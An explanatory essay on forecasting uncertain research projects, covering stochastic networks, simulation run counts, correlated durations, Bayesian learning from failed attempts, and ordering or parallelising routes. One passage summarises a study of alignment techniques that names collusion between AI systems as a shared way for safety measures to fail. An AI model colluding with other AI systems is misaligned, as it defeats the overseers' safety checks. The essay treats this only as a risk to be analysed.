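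Hardness describes the worst case, and many real networks are easier. The same paper's exact algorithm took under 50 milliseconds on each of 642 industrial workflows, to which the researchers had added random times and probabilities. A bank's loan process, reconstructed from 31,509 recorded cases, was harder. With every step fixed at its average duration, the algorithm found an expected time of 24 days and 1 hour in 40 milliseconds. When the researchers gave two parallel steps their recorded spread of durations, in two-hour intervals, the expected time rose to 24 days and 23 hours, and the calculation took almost six minutes. With one-hour intervals, the computer ran out of memory. A simulation would need two random draws per run to include the same detail.

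### Three researchers, organised in two ways

Enlow and Pritsker compared two ways three researchers might agree on the definition of a problem. In structure I, an idea passes between researchers through general discussion and then specific proposals, and it can return from proposals to discussion. When one researcher thinks the idea is ready, all three vote and the majority decides. In structure II, the three work in parallel through three phases before the vote, with less exchange between them. The votes need AND nodes, which Pritsker's algebra can't handle, so Enlow and Pritsker simulated each structure 400 times.

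| | Structure I | Structure II |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 0.535 | 0.4925 |
| Mean time given success | 588 | 1,470 |
| Standard deviation of that time | 317 | 1,411 |
| Shortest successful run | 128 | 16 |
| Longest successful run | 1,492 | 10,098 |

Structure I looks better on both counts, but 400 runs are few enough for chance to matter. The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *N* runs, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), or 0.025 for each structure. The gap between the two shares is 0.0425, and its standard error is √(0.025² + 0.025²) = 0.035, so the gap is 1.2 standard errors. If the two structures had the same chance of success, about 23% of such comparisons would show a gap at least this large. The simulation therefore gives no good reason to think that either structure succeeds more often.

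The standard error of a mean time is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of successful runs. That is 317/√214 = 22 time units for Structure I, which succeeded in 214 runs, and 1,411/√197 = 101 for Structure II, which succeeded in 197. The gap of 883 time units between the means has a standard error of 103, so it is more than eight standard errors wide, and chance can't plausibly explain it. The difference between the two networks is therefore firm, but it isn't evidence about real research teams, because Enlow and Pritsker chose the example to illustrate their method.

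Enlow and Pritsker also plot the chance of finishing by each date, counting only the runs that succeed. By time 760, structure I has finished in 152 of its 214 successful runs, or 71%. But another 186 runs never succeed, so the chance of having an agreed definition by then is 152 out of 400, or 38%. They suggest that managers reject any project if too low a percentage of its successful runs finish by a given date. A project that rarely succeeds, but does so quickly, would pass this test.

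### How many runs are enough

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. For the example project's 70% chance of success, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points after 400 runs and about half a point after 10,000. If the true success rates of the two structures differ by as much as the simulated ones, telling the structures apart would take about 2,500 runs of each, which would make the gap three standard errors wide.

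A planner who wants the whole distribution of finishing times needs a stricter rule. In *On Simulating Nondeterministic Stochastic Activity Networks*, Barbosa, Ferreira and colleagues bound the largest error anywhere on the estimated curve of the chance of finishing by each date. With 95% confidence, this error is at most 1.36/√*N*, where *N* is the number of runs and is large. Keeping the error within two percentage points therefore takes 4,624 runs for any network.

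Simulating rare outcomes takes more runs. The example project succeeds by route A in its sixth year in about three runs out of a thousand, so a simulation of 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of never showing this outcome. A planner who cares about an unlikely but very long delay should choose the number of runs based on how unlikely that delay is.

More runs bring the estimate closer to the value implied by the network, but that value is wrong if the inputs are wrong. Suppose route A's true chance of success at each attempt is 0.2 instead of 0.3, and it proves unworkable in 40% of cases instead of 30%. The project's true chance of success is then 60%. A simulation of 10,000 runs with the original figures would give about 70%, with a 95% margin of less than one point on either side. The narrow margin could make a planner more confident in an estimate that is ten points too high.

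NASA's Schedule Management Handbook (2020) recommends checking the inputs by first running the simulation with all the separate risks switched off, then switching them on one at a time with a probability of 100% to see what each one does. The analyst should also check that a risk with a 30% probability occurs in about 300 of 1,000 runs. These checks catch mistakes in building the model, but they can't show that a risk's real probability is 10% rather than 30%. The handbook also warns that experts tend to give too narrow a range for uncertain durations and tells analysts to widen it.

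### Durations that move together

The procedure above draws each duration separately, as if a long delay in one step had no bearing on the next. The *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, treats this as a source of error. GAO explains that if the estimates for design, fabrication and testing all assume a mature technology, all three will take longer when the technology isn't mature.

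In a series of steps, correlation widens the spread of the total. Suppose a project has ten steps in series, each with a mean of five months and a standard deviation of two. The total has a mean of 50 months, and its standard deviation is 6.3 months if the steps are independent. With a correlation of 0.3 between every two steps, the default that NASA recommends, the standard deviation is 12.2 months. The difference grows with the number of steps, and for a hundred such steps the standard deviation is 4% of the mean if they are independent and 22% if they are correlated. A planner who divides a project into many small steps and draws each one independently can therefore remove most of the uncertainty from the results without learning anything about the project.

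Correlation moves the middle of the distribution much less than the upper end. GAO simulated the construction of a house with and without a 90% correlation between related trades. Adding the correlation moved the date the builders had an even chance of meeting from February 25 to February 24, and the date they had an 80% chance of meeting from March 4 to March 9.

When steps run in parallel, the effect depends on the node where they meet. For example, two steps might each take either one year or three years, with equal odds.

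| Arrangement | Average time until both finish (AND) | Average time until one finishes (INCLUSIVE-OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, independent durations | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Two teams, durations always equal | 2 years | 2 years |
| One team, one step after the other | 4 years | 2 years |

At the AND node, correlation shortens the average wait, because a slow step no longer holds up a fast one. NASA says that ignoring correlation overstates the delay where parallel paths merge. At the INCLUSIVE-OR node, correlation removes the benefit of having two teams. A funder who backs two approaches hoping that one will be quick is therefore too optimistic if the same difficulty would slow both.

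GAO says that planners often have no data on correlation and must rely on expert judgement. Both agencies describe a way to avoid guessing a correlation for every pair of steps. The planner lists a cause of delay, gives it a probability and attaches it to every step it would affect. If the cause occurs in a run, it affects all of those steps, which makes them correlated.

### Steps that wait for staff

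In the last row of the table, the same people must do both steps, so the wait at the AND node rises to four years. A GERT simulation would give 2.5 years, because it starts each step as soon as the project reaches the node before it.

Pritsker later developed Q-GERT, where the Q stands for queue, to deal with this problem. Its networks include nodes where work waits until a server, such as an engineer or a machine, is free. The simulation procedure changes so that a step whose staff are busy joins a queue, and whenever a step ends, the computer frees its staff and starts the next step in the queue.

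The planner must also supply a rule for which job goes first when several need the same person, and this rule can matter as much as the durations. Suppose a project needs two jobs done by the same engineer. One takes three months. The other takes one month and starts an experiment that then runs unsupervised for six months. The project ends after seven months if the engineer does the short job first, and after ten if the long job goes first.

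Barbosa and colleagues propose another way to add limited resources. Each run would first draw all the outcomes and durations, which leaves a project with no uncertainty. A scheduling procedure would then fit that project to the available staff. This is convenient because good procedures exist for such projects. But the procedure could schedule around facts that no manager has at the time, such as that a test will fail in eight months. The simulated project would then finish sooner than a real one could.

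### Probabilistic branching in present-day schedules

Mirjalili, Barghi and Shadrokh Sikari (2025), in *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks*, call Monte Carlo simulation the de facto standard for analysing uncertainty in practice. The usual form, schedule risk analysis, starts from a schedule in which every task happens, as PERT does, but calculates the results better. According to GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, the computer draws a duration for each task from its lowest, most likely and highest values, then works out a new critical path and new dates.

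Probabilistic branching adds tasks that happen only in some runs. GAO's *Probabilistic Branching* gives the example of testing a satellite or a software program. Schedules often assume the test will succeed, but if it fails, the staff must find the cause, plan and carry out a repair, and test again. GAO then applies the method to the house. After the owner's final inspection, there is a 70% chance the contractor corrects the defects within a week. In the other 30% of cases, the two sides argue for 15 working days and spend another 30 in mediation, which delays the owner's acceptance by 40 working days.

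The simulated completion dates form two humps, one for each outcome. Adding the branch moves the date that the builders have an 80% chance of meeting back six weeks, from March 4 to April 15, because nearly all of the slowest 30% of runs are disputes. The date also depends heavily on the chosen confidence level. GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration’s Schedule Management Handbook* reports that NASA normally plans its projects for a 70% chance of meeting both budget and schedule. For the house, a date with a 70% chance would lie at the edge between the humps. It would fall in the early hump if the real chance of a dispute were 25%, and in the late one if it were 35%.

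Many organisations don't put such branches into their schedules. Malone (2023), in *Managing Schedule Risk Expectations*, describes programmes that look up risks in a table of likelihoods and impacts and turn the delay into a cost, without adding the extra tasks to the schedule. A drawback, according to Malone, is that a risk with a probability below 50% is unlikely to count. In the house example, such a rule would ignore the dispute. Malone recommends simulating the branch inside the schedule, and also finds two humps when a failure can occur.

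The NASA handbook simulates a risk as an event that either occurs or doesn't in each run, and draws a delay when it occurs. It also warns that tests, which project managers often list as measures that reduce a risk, can reveal that something has gone wrong but don't make this any less likely. A test therefore belongs at a probabilistic node in a branching network.

In GAO's two examples, the extra tasks lead back to the original plan, so the project always finishes. Barbosa and colleagues simulate a software project that can also end early, with 27 activities and seven loops. The client accepts the contract in 55% of cases, and otherwise the developers abandon the project. The simulated times again form two humps, from 7 to 16 days and from 37 to 60. Their curves imply an average of about 31 days, but none of the 4,624 runs came close to that length. The model has a single end node for both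 outcomes, so the completion times include abandoned projects, which make up the entire early hump. Read alone, the curve of completion times would suggest a 46% chance of finishing within 16 days, although no project that delivers the software takes less than 37.

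## What a failed attempt teaches

The formula for a loop, *p*ₐ / (1 − *p*_b), holds only if the odds are the same on every pass. Enlow and Pritsker warned about this when they applied GERT to research. They wrote that a loop must lead back to a point of regeneration, where the project starts afresh with the same odds as before. They seriously doubted that real research ever has such a point. Researchers would have to remember none of their past work, and so couldn't learn from their mistakes.

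Their remedy is to draw the repeated part of the network again, as a copy in series with the original. The copy has the same structure but can have different probabilities and durations. They drew the definition of a problem this way, with a new copy for each attempt and a return to the original need after the fifth failure. They expected later attempts to take less time and to be more likely to succeed. They also saw an advantage in having to draw every attempt, because it makes managers look closely at the time and money they are committing.

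Enlow and Pritsker still allowed a loop where the problem changes. Their example is a group that sets out to start cars in the Alaskan winter and finds that the real need is to get workers from their housing to a factory. What the group learned about warming motor oil won't help it plan public transport. They also allowed a loop where each attempt is distinctly different from the last, such as tests of different configurations of the zone-refining apparatus. This is harder to defend, because if zone refining could not purify silicon at all, every configuration would fail. Each failure should therefore make the researchers a little more doubtful of the method.

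### One route, two explanations for the same odds

A failure can therefore lower the odds of the next attempt as well as raise them. Suppose two planners agree that the first attempt at a route has a 30% chance of success. One uses a constant-odds model, in which every attempt has a 30% chance. The other uses a feasibility model, in which there is a 50% chance that the route is feasible. If it is, each attempt has a 60% chance of success, and if it isn't, no attempt can succeed. The first attempt's chance is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, the same as in the constant-odds model.

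The models diverge after the first failure. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how likely it made the observed result. A feasible route fails 40% of the time and an infeasible one always fails, so

P(feasible after one failure) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29.

The next attempt then has a 0.29 × 0.6 = 17% chance of succeeding. After a second failure, the route has a 0.08 / 0.58 = 14% chance of being feasible, and the next attempt has an 8% chance of succeeding. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies the same kind of model to a requirement that an AI agent might be able to recover by searching.

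The table adds a third model, in which the researchers' chance of success rises by ten percentage points with each attempt, as Enlow and Pritsker might have expected.

| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed | Constant odds | Researchers improve | Route may be infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 17% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 8% |
| 4 | 30% | 60% | 4% |
| 5 | 30% | 70% | 1% |
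| Success within five attempts | 83% | 97% | 49% |

The feasibility model has the lowest chance of success, but with unlimited retries its successes take only 1.67 attempts on average, compared with 3.33 when the odds are constant.

A failure lowers the estimated chance of success more when the planner was less sure of that chance. If the route's true chance per attempt is fixed, and the planner's beliefs about it have mean *m* and variance *v*, the estimate after one failure is *m* − *v* / (1 − *m*). In the feasibility model the true chance is equally likely to be 0 or 60%, so *v* is 0.09 and the estimate falls by 13 points, from 30% to 17%. If the planner instead thought it equally likely to be 20% or 40%, *v* would be 0.01 and the estimate would fall by little more than one point, to 29%.

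What a failed attempt teaches also depends on how much of the route it tested. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on planning uncertain projects, considers an approach with three steps and ten ways to try each. If the steps depend on one another, there are 1,000 combinations, and a failed experiment may rule out only one. If a feasible route had only a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, one failure would lower a 50% belief in its feasibility to 49.97%. The essay therefore recommends asking why an attempt failed, since the reason may rule out many other combinations.

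### When a loop is still correct

The example project has a loop on route A, and its probabilities are consistent with the route being either feasible or infeasible from the start, without the team knowing which. Suppose route A has a 50% chance of being feasible. If it is, each attempt has a 60% chance of success and otherwise fails in a fixable way. If it isn't, each attempt has a 60% chance of revealing this and otherwise fails in a way that looks fixable. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of succeeding, a 40% chance of failing in a way that looks fixable and a 30% chance of proving the route unworkable, as in the example project.

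A fixable failure is equally likely whether or not the route is feasible, so the researchers' belief that it is feasible stays at 50%, and they return to a true regeneration point. If infeasibility were easier or harder to detect, a fixable failure would change that belief, and the loop would no longer be correct.

| Chance that an attempt exposes an infeasible route | Belief that the route is feasible after one fixable failure | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
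|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 17% |
| 30% | 36% | 22% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 80% | 48% |

In the last row, researchers can be more confident in the route after a fixable failure than before they began, because if the route were infeasible, the attempt would probably have shown that. A planner who wants to use a loop should therefore ask whether the same failure would be as likely on a route that can't work.

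### Records of repeated attempts

Repeated failure can lower the odds that the next attempt succeeds, even when the task itself doesn't change. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, study language models that try the same problem many times while a program checks each answer. They assume that each problem has its own constant chance *p* of being solved per attempt, so a loop with a fixed chance of success describes any single problem correctly. But the share of all problems still unsolved after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and for many tasks this falls in proportion to *k*^−α, with α commonly between zero and one. If α is 0.5, a problem still unsolved after ten attempts has about a 5% chance of being solved on the next, and one still unsolved after a hundred has about a 0.5% chance, because the easier problems have mostly been solved by then. A planner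 who gave every problem the average chance would expect the remaining ones to be solved much sooner.

People can also learn between attempts. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, tested this on 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, on start-ups backed by venture capital and on attacks by terrorist organisations. In all three datasets, the last failure in a streak was better than the first, though the evidence for start-ups was weaker. Constant odds would produce no such improvement. Long streaks were also more common than under constant odds, whereas they should be rarer if everyone simply learned from failure.

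In Yin and colleagues' model, people build each new attempt partly from the best pieces of recent ones. Those who draw on enough past attempts keep improving, while those who draw on too few stagnate. The data show a similar split. People and groups that eventually succeeded performed no better at first than those that never succeeded, but the time between their failures shrank, a difference visible by the second failure.

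The long streaks alone don't establish this model, because Meir and colleagues produce them with fixed but unequal odds. The improvement within streaks is harder to explain that way. The study doesn't follow repeated attempts at one research problem, since an investigator's next application may propose a different project. It does suggest that Enlow and Pritsker were right to expect shorter and better later attempts from some teams, but not from all. A planner who can't tell which kind of team is at work needs the feasibility model again, this time because the team is uncertain instead of the route.

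### When one route's failure bears on another

In the example project, route B's 40% is its chance of success after route A has failed. If an expert estimates that route B has a 40% chance on its own, and a planner puts that number on the branch, the planner is assuming that the two routes are independent.

Suppose instead that both routes need the same premise, which has a 60% chance of being true. Overall, A still has a 50% chance of success and B a 40% chance, so if the premise is true, A's chance is 0.5 / 0.6 = 83% and B's is 0.4 / 0.6 = 67%. A fails with the premise true in 0.6 × 0.17 = 10% of cases and with the premise false in 40%. After A fails, the premise is therefore true in only 0.1 / 0.5 = 20% of cases, and B's chance of success drops from 40% to 0.2 × 0.67 = 13%. The project's chance of success falls from 70% to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.13 = 57%.

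The mean time given success also falls, from 2.24 to 1.90 years, because the lost successes are the late ones on route B.

A's failure can also make B more likely to succeed, as when the two rest on rival explanations that can't both be true. Two projects can therefore have the same separate success rates for A and B but differ greatly in how A's failure changes B's chances.

| Relation between the routes | B's chance after A fails | Project's chance |
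|---|---|---|
| B works only if A does | 0% | 50% |
| Both need a premise with probability 0.6 | 13% | 57% |
| Independent | 40% | 70% |
| At most one can work | 80% | 90% |

Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, describe a case where both effects occur at once. After Alphonse Laveran found the malaria parasite in 1880, researchers had to learn how it spread. Failing to find it in soil would make a researcher doubt that the available methods could detect it at all. But if the methods could detect it, and it lived in only one place, the failure would make it more likely that the parasite lived in water.

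In their model, at most one of many equally likely projects can succeed. Suppose there are ten projects and an 80% chance that one of them works, so each starts with an 8% chance. After five have failed, the chance that one of the remaining five works has fallen to 67%, but each one's chance has risen to 13%. Someone can therefore reasonably become more pessimistic about the whole search and more optimistic about the next project, which affects when to stop.

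Drug companies behave as if different routes can fail for the same reasons. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied projects in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works, between 1997 and 2014. When a rival's drug for the same disease market with the same technology failed, firms more than doubled their rate of ending their own project. When the rival shared only the technology, the rate rose by 18%, and when it shared only the market, the rate didn't change on average. Krieger ran several checks to rule out that the projects were failing together for a common reason. Whether firms were learning from a rival's failure or the projects had a common reason to fail, a planner would have reason not to treat such routes as independent, though the firms' reactions don't show how strong the dependence is.

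Shared causes of failure matter most when a plan relies on many alternatives. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Even a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten would make joint failure a hundred million times more likely than if the failures were independent.

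Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Training on human feedback is vulnerable to five. Weak-to-strong generalization and training on AI feedback are vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between AI systems. They call this analysis exploratory, and it concerns techniques that fail in use. Research routes could also share causes of failure, for example if several agendas assume that judging an AI system's work is easier than doing it.

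### Problems of unknown difficulty

Routes can also fail for a shared reason when the problem itself is hard, even if they have no premise in common. When an approach fails, the approach may be bad or the problem may be hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can work on existing approaches or spend resources to think of new ones. Each approach is either valid or flawed, independently of the others, and only a valid one can succeed. The problem is either easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed more slowly if it is hard.

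In a simplified version with separate attempts, each approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. An attempt on a valid approach succeeds with probability 0.8 if the problem is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. The researchers try approach 1 once, then approach 2 once, and both attempts fail.

| | At the start | After approach 1 fails | After approach 2 also fails |
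|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is hard | 50% | 61% | 71% |
| Approach 1 is valid | 50% | 35% | 39% |
| Next attempt on approach 1 succeeds | 22.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| First attempt on a new approach succeeds | 22.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |

When approach 2 fails after approach 1 has already failed, approach 1 becomes more likely to be valid, because a hard problem now seems the better explanation for both failures. Retrying approach 1 and trying a new approach both become less likely to succeed, but the new approach's chances fall more, so its advantage over approach 1 shrinks.

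Wu proves that this changes the best way to work. If the difficulty is known, the researcher gives each approach a fixed amount of effort and never returns to it. If it is unknown, the researcher alternates between new approaches and old ones, and puts more effort into the existing ones before starting each new approach than before starting the previous one. In one of Wu's numerical examples, the researcher works on approach 1 until time 1.06, then on approach 2 until 2.12, and divides effort between them until 2.25 before starting a third.

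Repeated failures make a problem look harder only up to a point. In the simplified version, the probability that the problem is hard is 75% after three failures on each of two approaches, but only 56% after twenty on each. By then the most likely explanation is that both approaches are flawed, and failing with a flawed approach gives no information about difficulty. In Wu's model, the researcher therefore keeps thinking of new approaches if a hard problem is still solvable, but stops after a limited number if it is impossible.

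The example project can't represent this behaviour, because no branch leads from route B back to route A. Adding that branch wouldn't be enough, since the odds on returning to A would have to depend on what had happened on both routes.

### Putting memory into the network

A network can represent past failures if it has more nodes, as Enlow and Pritsker proposed. In the feasibility model, the planner would draw one node for each attempt, with success probabilities of 30%, 17%, 8% and so on. Each node shows how many attempts have failed, so the reductions for branches in series and parallel still work. But the number of nodes grows quickly when researchers can switch between routes. A route with up to five failures has six possible records, from none to five. Two such routes have 36 combinations, and five have 7,776. Wu's model similarly has to track the effort spent on every approach. Rules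 that score each approach separately don't work, because effort on one changes the prospects of the others.

Alternatively, the planner can add a hidden state, a fact that is settled at the start but that the researchers can't see. For the feasibility model, an extra node at the start sends half of the runs into a loop where each attempt has a 60% chance of success, and the other half into a loop that never succeeds. Every node has the EXCLUSIVE-OR input rule, so Pritsker's algebra applies and gives

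*w*(*s*) = 0.5 × 0.6*e*ˢ / (1 − 0.4*e*ˢ).

At *s* = 0 this equals 0.5, the chance that the route is feasible. The network now contains two copies of the route, and the number of copies doubles with each further yes-or-no fact, so ten such facts would need 1,024. The planner must also make sure that the simulated researchers' choices depend only on results they have seen, not on the hidden state. If they gave up early only on infeasible routes, the simulated project would waste less time than any real one could.

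A Monte Carlo simulation can apply the same idea with one additional draw per run. The computer first draws whether the shared premise is true, with probability 0.6, and uses that result for the whole run.

| Outcome | Premise true | Premise false |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt at route A succeeds | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attempt at route A fails in a fixable way | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Attempt at route A proves it unworkable | 0.1 | 0.6 |
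| Route B succeeds | 0.67 | 0 |

Averaged over the premise, route A's three probabilities at the first attempt are still 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, but the project now succeeds in 57% of runs. The computer must draw the premise only once per run. If it drew the premise again at each step, route A's failure would contain no information about route B, and the success rate would return to 70%. Ten premises need only ten draws per run, so the size of the network is no longer the obstacle.

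The remaining difficulty is estimating the probabilities. The feasibility model needs two where a simple loop needs one. A planner who allowed for every pattern of success and failure across ten routes would need 1,023. Assuming a single shared premise reduces this to eleven, one for the premise and one for each route, but the planner must have identified the right premise. Records of first attempts can't supply these probabilities, because a route with a steady 30% chance of success and one that may be infeasible can succeed equally often on the first try. The planner needs records of what happened after a failure, on routes similar enough to compare.

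## Choosing the order of routes, running them in parallel and stopping

In the example project, the researchers always begin with route A and turn to route B when A proves unworkable, because the planner drew the branches that way. A real team could begin with B, work on both routes at once, or stop after A. To allow for these choices, the planner adds nodes where the researchers choose the outgoing branch, rather than leaving it to chance. Solving the network then gives both a forecast and a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next step. Coolen, Wei and colleagues, in *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource*, draw a policy as a tree that forks after every activity, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each decision in the tree can depend only on results already known.

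To compare policies, the planner has to say what success is worth. Suppose the goal of the example project is worth *V* years of the team's work. The planner starts with the last decision and works backwards, a procedure with the name dynamic programming. Route B costs two years and succeeds in 40% of cases, so trying it is worth 0.4*V* − 2, and the team should do so only if *V* is more than 5. The value *a* of starting route A includes the retries and whatever B offers afterwards:

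*a* = 0.3*V* − 1 + 0.4*a* + 0.3*b*,

where *b* is either 0.4*V* − 2 or zero, whichever is larger. If *V* is 10, then *b* is 2 and *a* is 4.33. If *V* is 4, then *b* is zero and *a* is only 0.33.

| Value of success, in years of work | Best policy | Chance of success | Expected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.3 | Don't start | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 to 5 | Route A with retries, then stop | 0.50 | 1.67 years |
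| Above 5 | Route A with retries, then route B | 0.70 | 2.67 years |

The project's 70% chance of success therefore holds only if the goal is worth more than five years of work, because if it were worth less, a sensible team would not carry out the network as drawn.

### Sorting by swapping neighbours

The table is based on the assumption that A should come before B. We can find the best order for any number of steps with a short argument.

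Suppose that all the steps of a project must succeed, and that the team abandons the project at the first failure. Two neighbouring steps, *i* and *j*, take times *t*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ and succeed with probabilities *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ. If *i* comes first, the two steps cost *t*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ*t*ⱼ on average, because the team reaches *j* only if *i* succeeds. If *j* comes first, they cost *t*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ*t*ᵢ. Putting *i* first is cheaper when

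(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *t*ᵢ > (1 − *p*ⱼ) / *t*ⱼ.

The best plan starts with the step that has the highest probability of failure divided by its duration, and continues in descending order of that ratio. Any plan that breaks this order has two neighbouring steps in the wrong order, and swapping them saves time on average. The swap doesn't affect the rest of the plan, because the team reaches the later steps only if both steps succeed, whichever comes first.

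If any one route is enough, the team tries the second route only when the first fails. The expected time is *t*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*t*ⱼ if the team starts with route *i* and *t*ⱼ + (1 − *p*ⱼ)*t*ᵢ if it starts with route *j*, where *t* is the time a route takes and *p* is its probability of success. The team should therefore start with the route that has the highest probability of success per unit of time.

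Leus and De Reyck's 2008 slides on scheduling projects whose activities can fail, *Ordonnancement de projets avec échec des activités*, credit the rule for steps that must all succeed to a 1960 paper by Mitten. The review *Sequential testing problem* (2025) gives both rules for tests that cost money instead of time.

In the example project, route A takes 1.67 years on average, including retries, and succeeds half the time, so its chance of success per expected year of work is 0.5 / 1.67 = 0.30. Route B's is 0.4 / 2 = 0.20, so A should come first. Starting with A takes 1.67 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.67 expected years of work, and starting with B takes 2 + 0.6 × 1.67 = 3.0. The chance of eventual success is 70% in either order.

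The rule minimises expected work, but it may not give the best chance of success by a deadline. Suppose one route takes a year and has a 30% chance of success, while another takes two years and has a 50% chance. The rule puts the one-year route first because its chance of success per year is higher, 0.30 against 0.25. But a team with only two years that starts with this route won't have time to finish the other, so its chance of success is 30% instead of the 50% it would get from starting with the two-year route.

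The swapping argument also treats the routes as independent. This matters little with only two routes, because the expected cost of starting with A depends on how often A fails, not on how its failure changes B's chance of success. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) derives the same ratio for a broken system with exactly one faulty component, where finding one component sound makes all the others more likely to be faulty. With three or more routes that share a premise, one failure can change the ranking of the rest, and a fixed order may no longer be best.

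Planners often know a probability only roughly. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) studies tests whose chances of success lie somewhere in known ranges. If testing stops only after enough successes, the expected cost is highest when every chance is at the bottom of its range. Suppose two one-year routes have chances of 15–45% and 18–22%. A planner who uses the midpoints starts with the 15–45% route, but one who wants to limit the worst case starts with the 18–22% route.

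### When a failure shows itself

Jacob Steinhardt's 2018 essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* applies this reasoning to research projects whose parts must all succeed. Steinhardt used to do the easy parts first, then hit a fundamental obstacle in a hard part and have to scrap the whole plan. Doing the hardest part first isn't quite right either, because people may call a task hard when it is long but almost sure to work. Steinhardt recommends starting with the task that is most informative per unit of time, and gives two ways to measure this.

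One way to order tasks is by the expected time saved. Suppose a route needs both an easy task, which takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard task, which takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If the team starts with the easy task, it avoids 240 minutes of work in the 10% of cases where that task fails, an average saving of 24 minutes. If it starts with the hard task, it avoids 30 minutes of work in 60% of cases, an average of 18. The easy task should therefore come first.

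The other measure is the failure rate. It assumes that a task's chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the work has lasted. A task with success probability *p* and length *T* then has a failure rate of ln(1/*p*) / *T*. This is 0.0035 per minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so by this measure the hard task should come first.

The two measures disagree because they make different assumptions about when the team learns that a task has failed. If failures show only at the end, the hard task always takes four hours. If they can show at any moment, the hard task often ends early and takes 157 minutes on average, while the easy task's average drops only from 30 minutes to 28.5. Using these average times in the swapping rule gives 0.6 / 157 = 0.0038 for the hard task, which is exactly its failure rate. Both measures therefore apply the same rule to different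 durations.

| When failures show | Expected work, easy task first | Expected work, hard task first |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 246 minutes | 252 minutes |
| At any moment | 169.9 minutes | 168.5 minutes |

The table also shows that the order of two tasks matters little when they score about the same. Steinhardt prefers the failure rate partly because comparing the time saved under every possible order soon becomes unmanageable, since ten tasks have 3.6 million orders. The swapping argument makes that comparison unnecessary, because sorting by failure probability per unit of time finds the best order.

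Steinhardt expects a larger gain from changing the tasks so that failures show early. The essay calls this de-risking: finding a low-effort way to become confident about whether a task is feasible before carrying it out. For example, researchers who need a large dataset to train a model can download and inspect a few thousand examples before building the rest. They can also replace a difficult component with a version that has an unfair advantage, for instance access to the test answers. If the system still performs badly, there is no point in building the real component. Steinhardt advises de-risking every part of a project as far as possible before executing any of them.

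De-risking a route can change the best order. If a three-month pilot caught every failure of route B, B would take 0.25 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.05 years on average and still succeed in 40% of cases. That is a 0.38 chance of success per year of work, compared with 0.30 for A, so the team would start with B, and the project's expected work would fall from 2.67 to 2.05 years. If the pilot caught only half of the failures, A would still come first, but running the pilot before B would reduce the expected work to 2.49 years. The order changes only if the pilot catches more than about three quarters of the failures.

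### Two routes at once

With a second team, the researchers don't have to choose an order. In the table, both teams start together and stop as soon as either succeeds.

| | A, then B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| Success within one year | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Success within two years | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Success within three years | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Success at any time | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Expected work | 2.67 team-years | 3.26 team-years |

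With both routes running in parallel, the chance of success within two years is 1 − 0.58 × 0.6, or about 0.65, because the project misses that deadline only if neither route has succeeded by then. Parallel work makes success earlier but no more likely in the end. The 0.6 team-years of extra work raise the chance of success by 23 percentage points for a funder with a two-year deadline, but by less than two points for one with a five-year deadline. This assumes that the routes are independent. If both need the shared premise from the previous section, the chance of success within two years is only 0.54.

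Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, add that parallel work gives managers better information for choosing between approaches. From actual projects and a simulation, they conclude that managers can collect the economic data they need for this choice, and that ignoring such data is costly.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells the economist Richard Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft, which shows what the information from prototypes is worth. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to develop. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. If several prototypes reveal good designs, the Air Force picks one, and if none does, it develops a poor one. Scherer adds the option of building up to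 three prototypes one after another. The last column counts each month as $1 million, Nelson's assumed cost of delay.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
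| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

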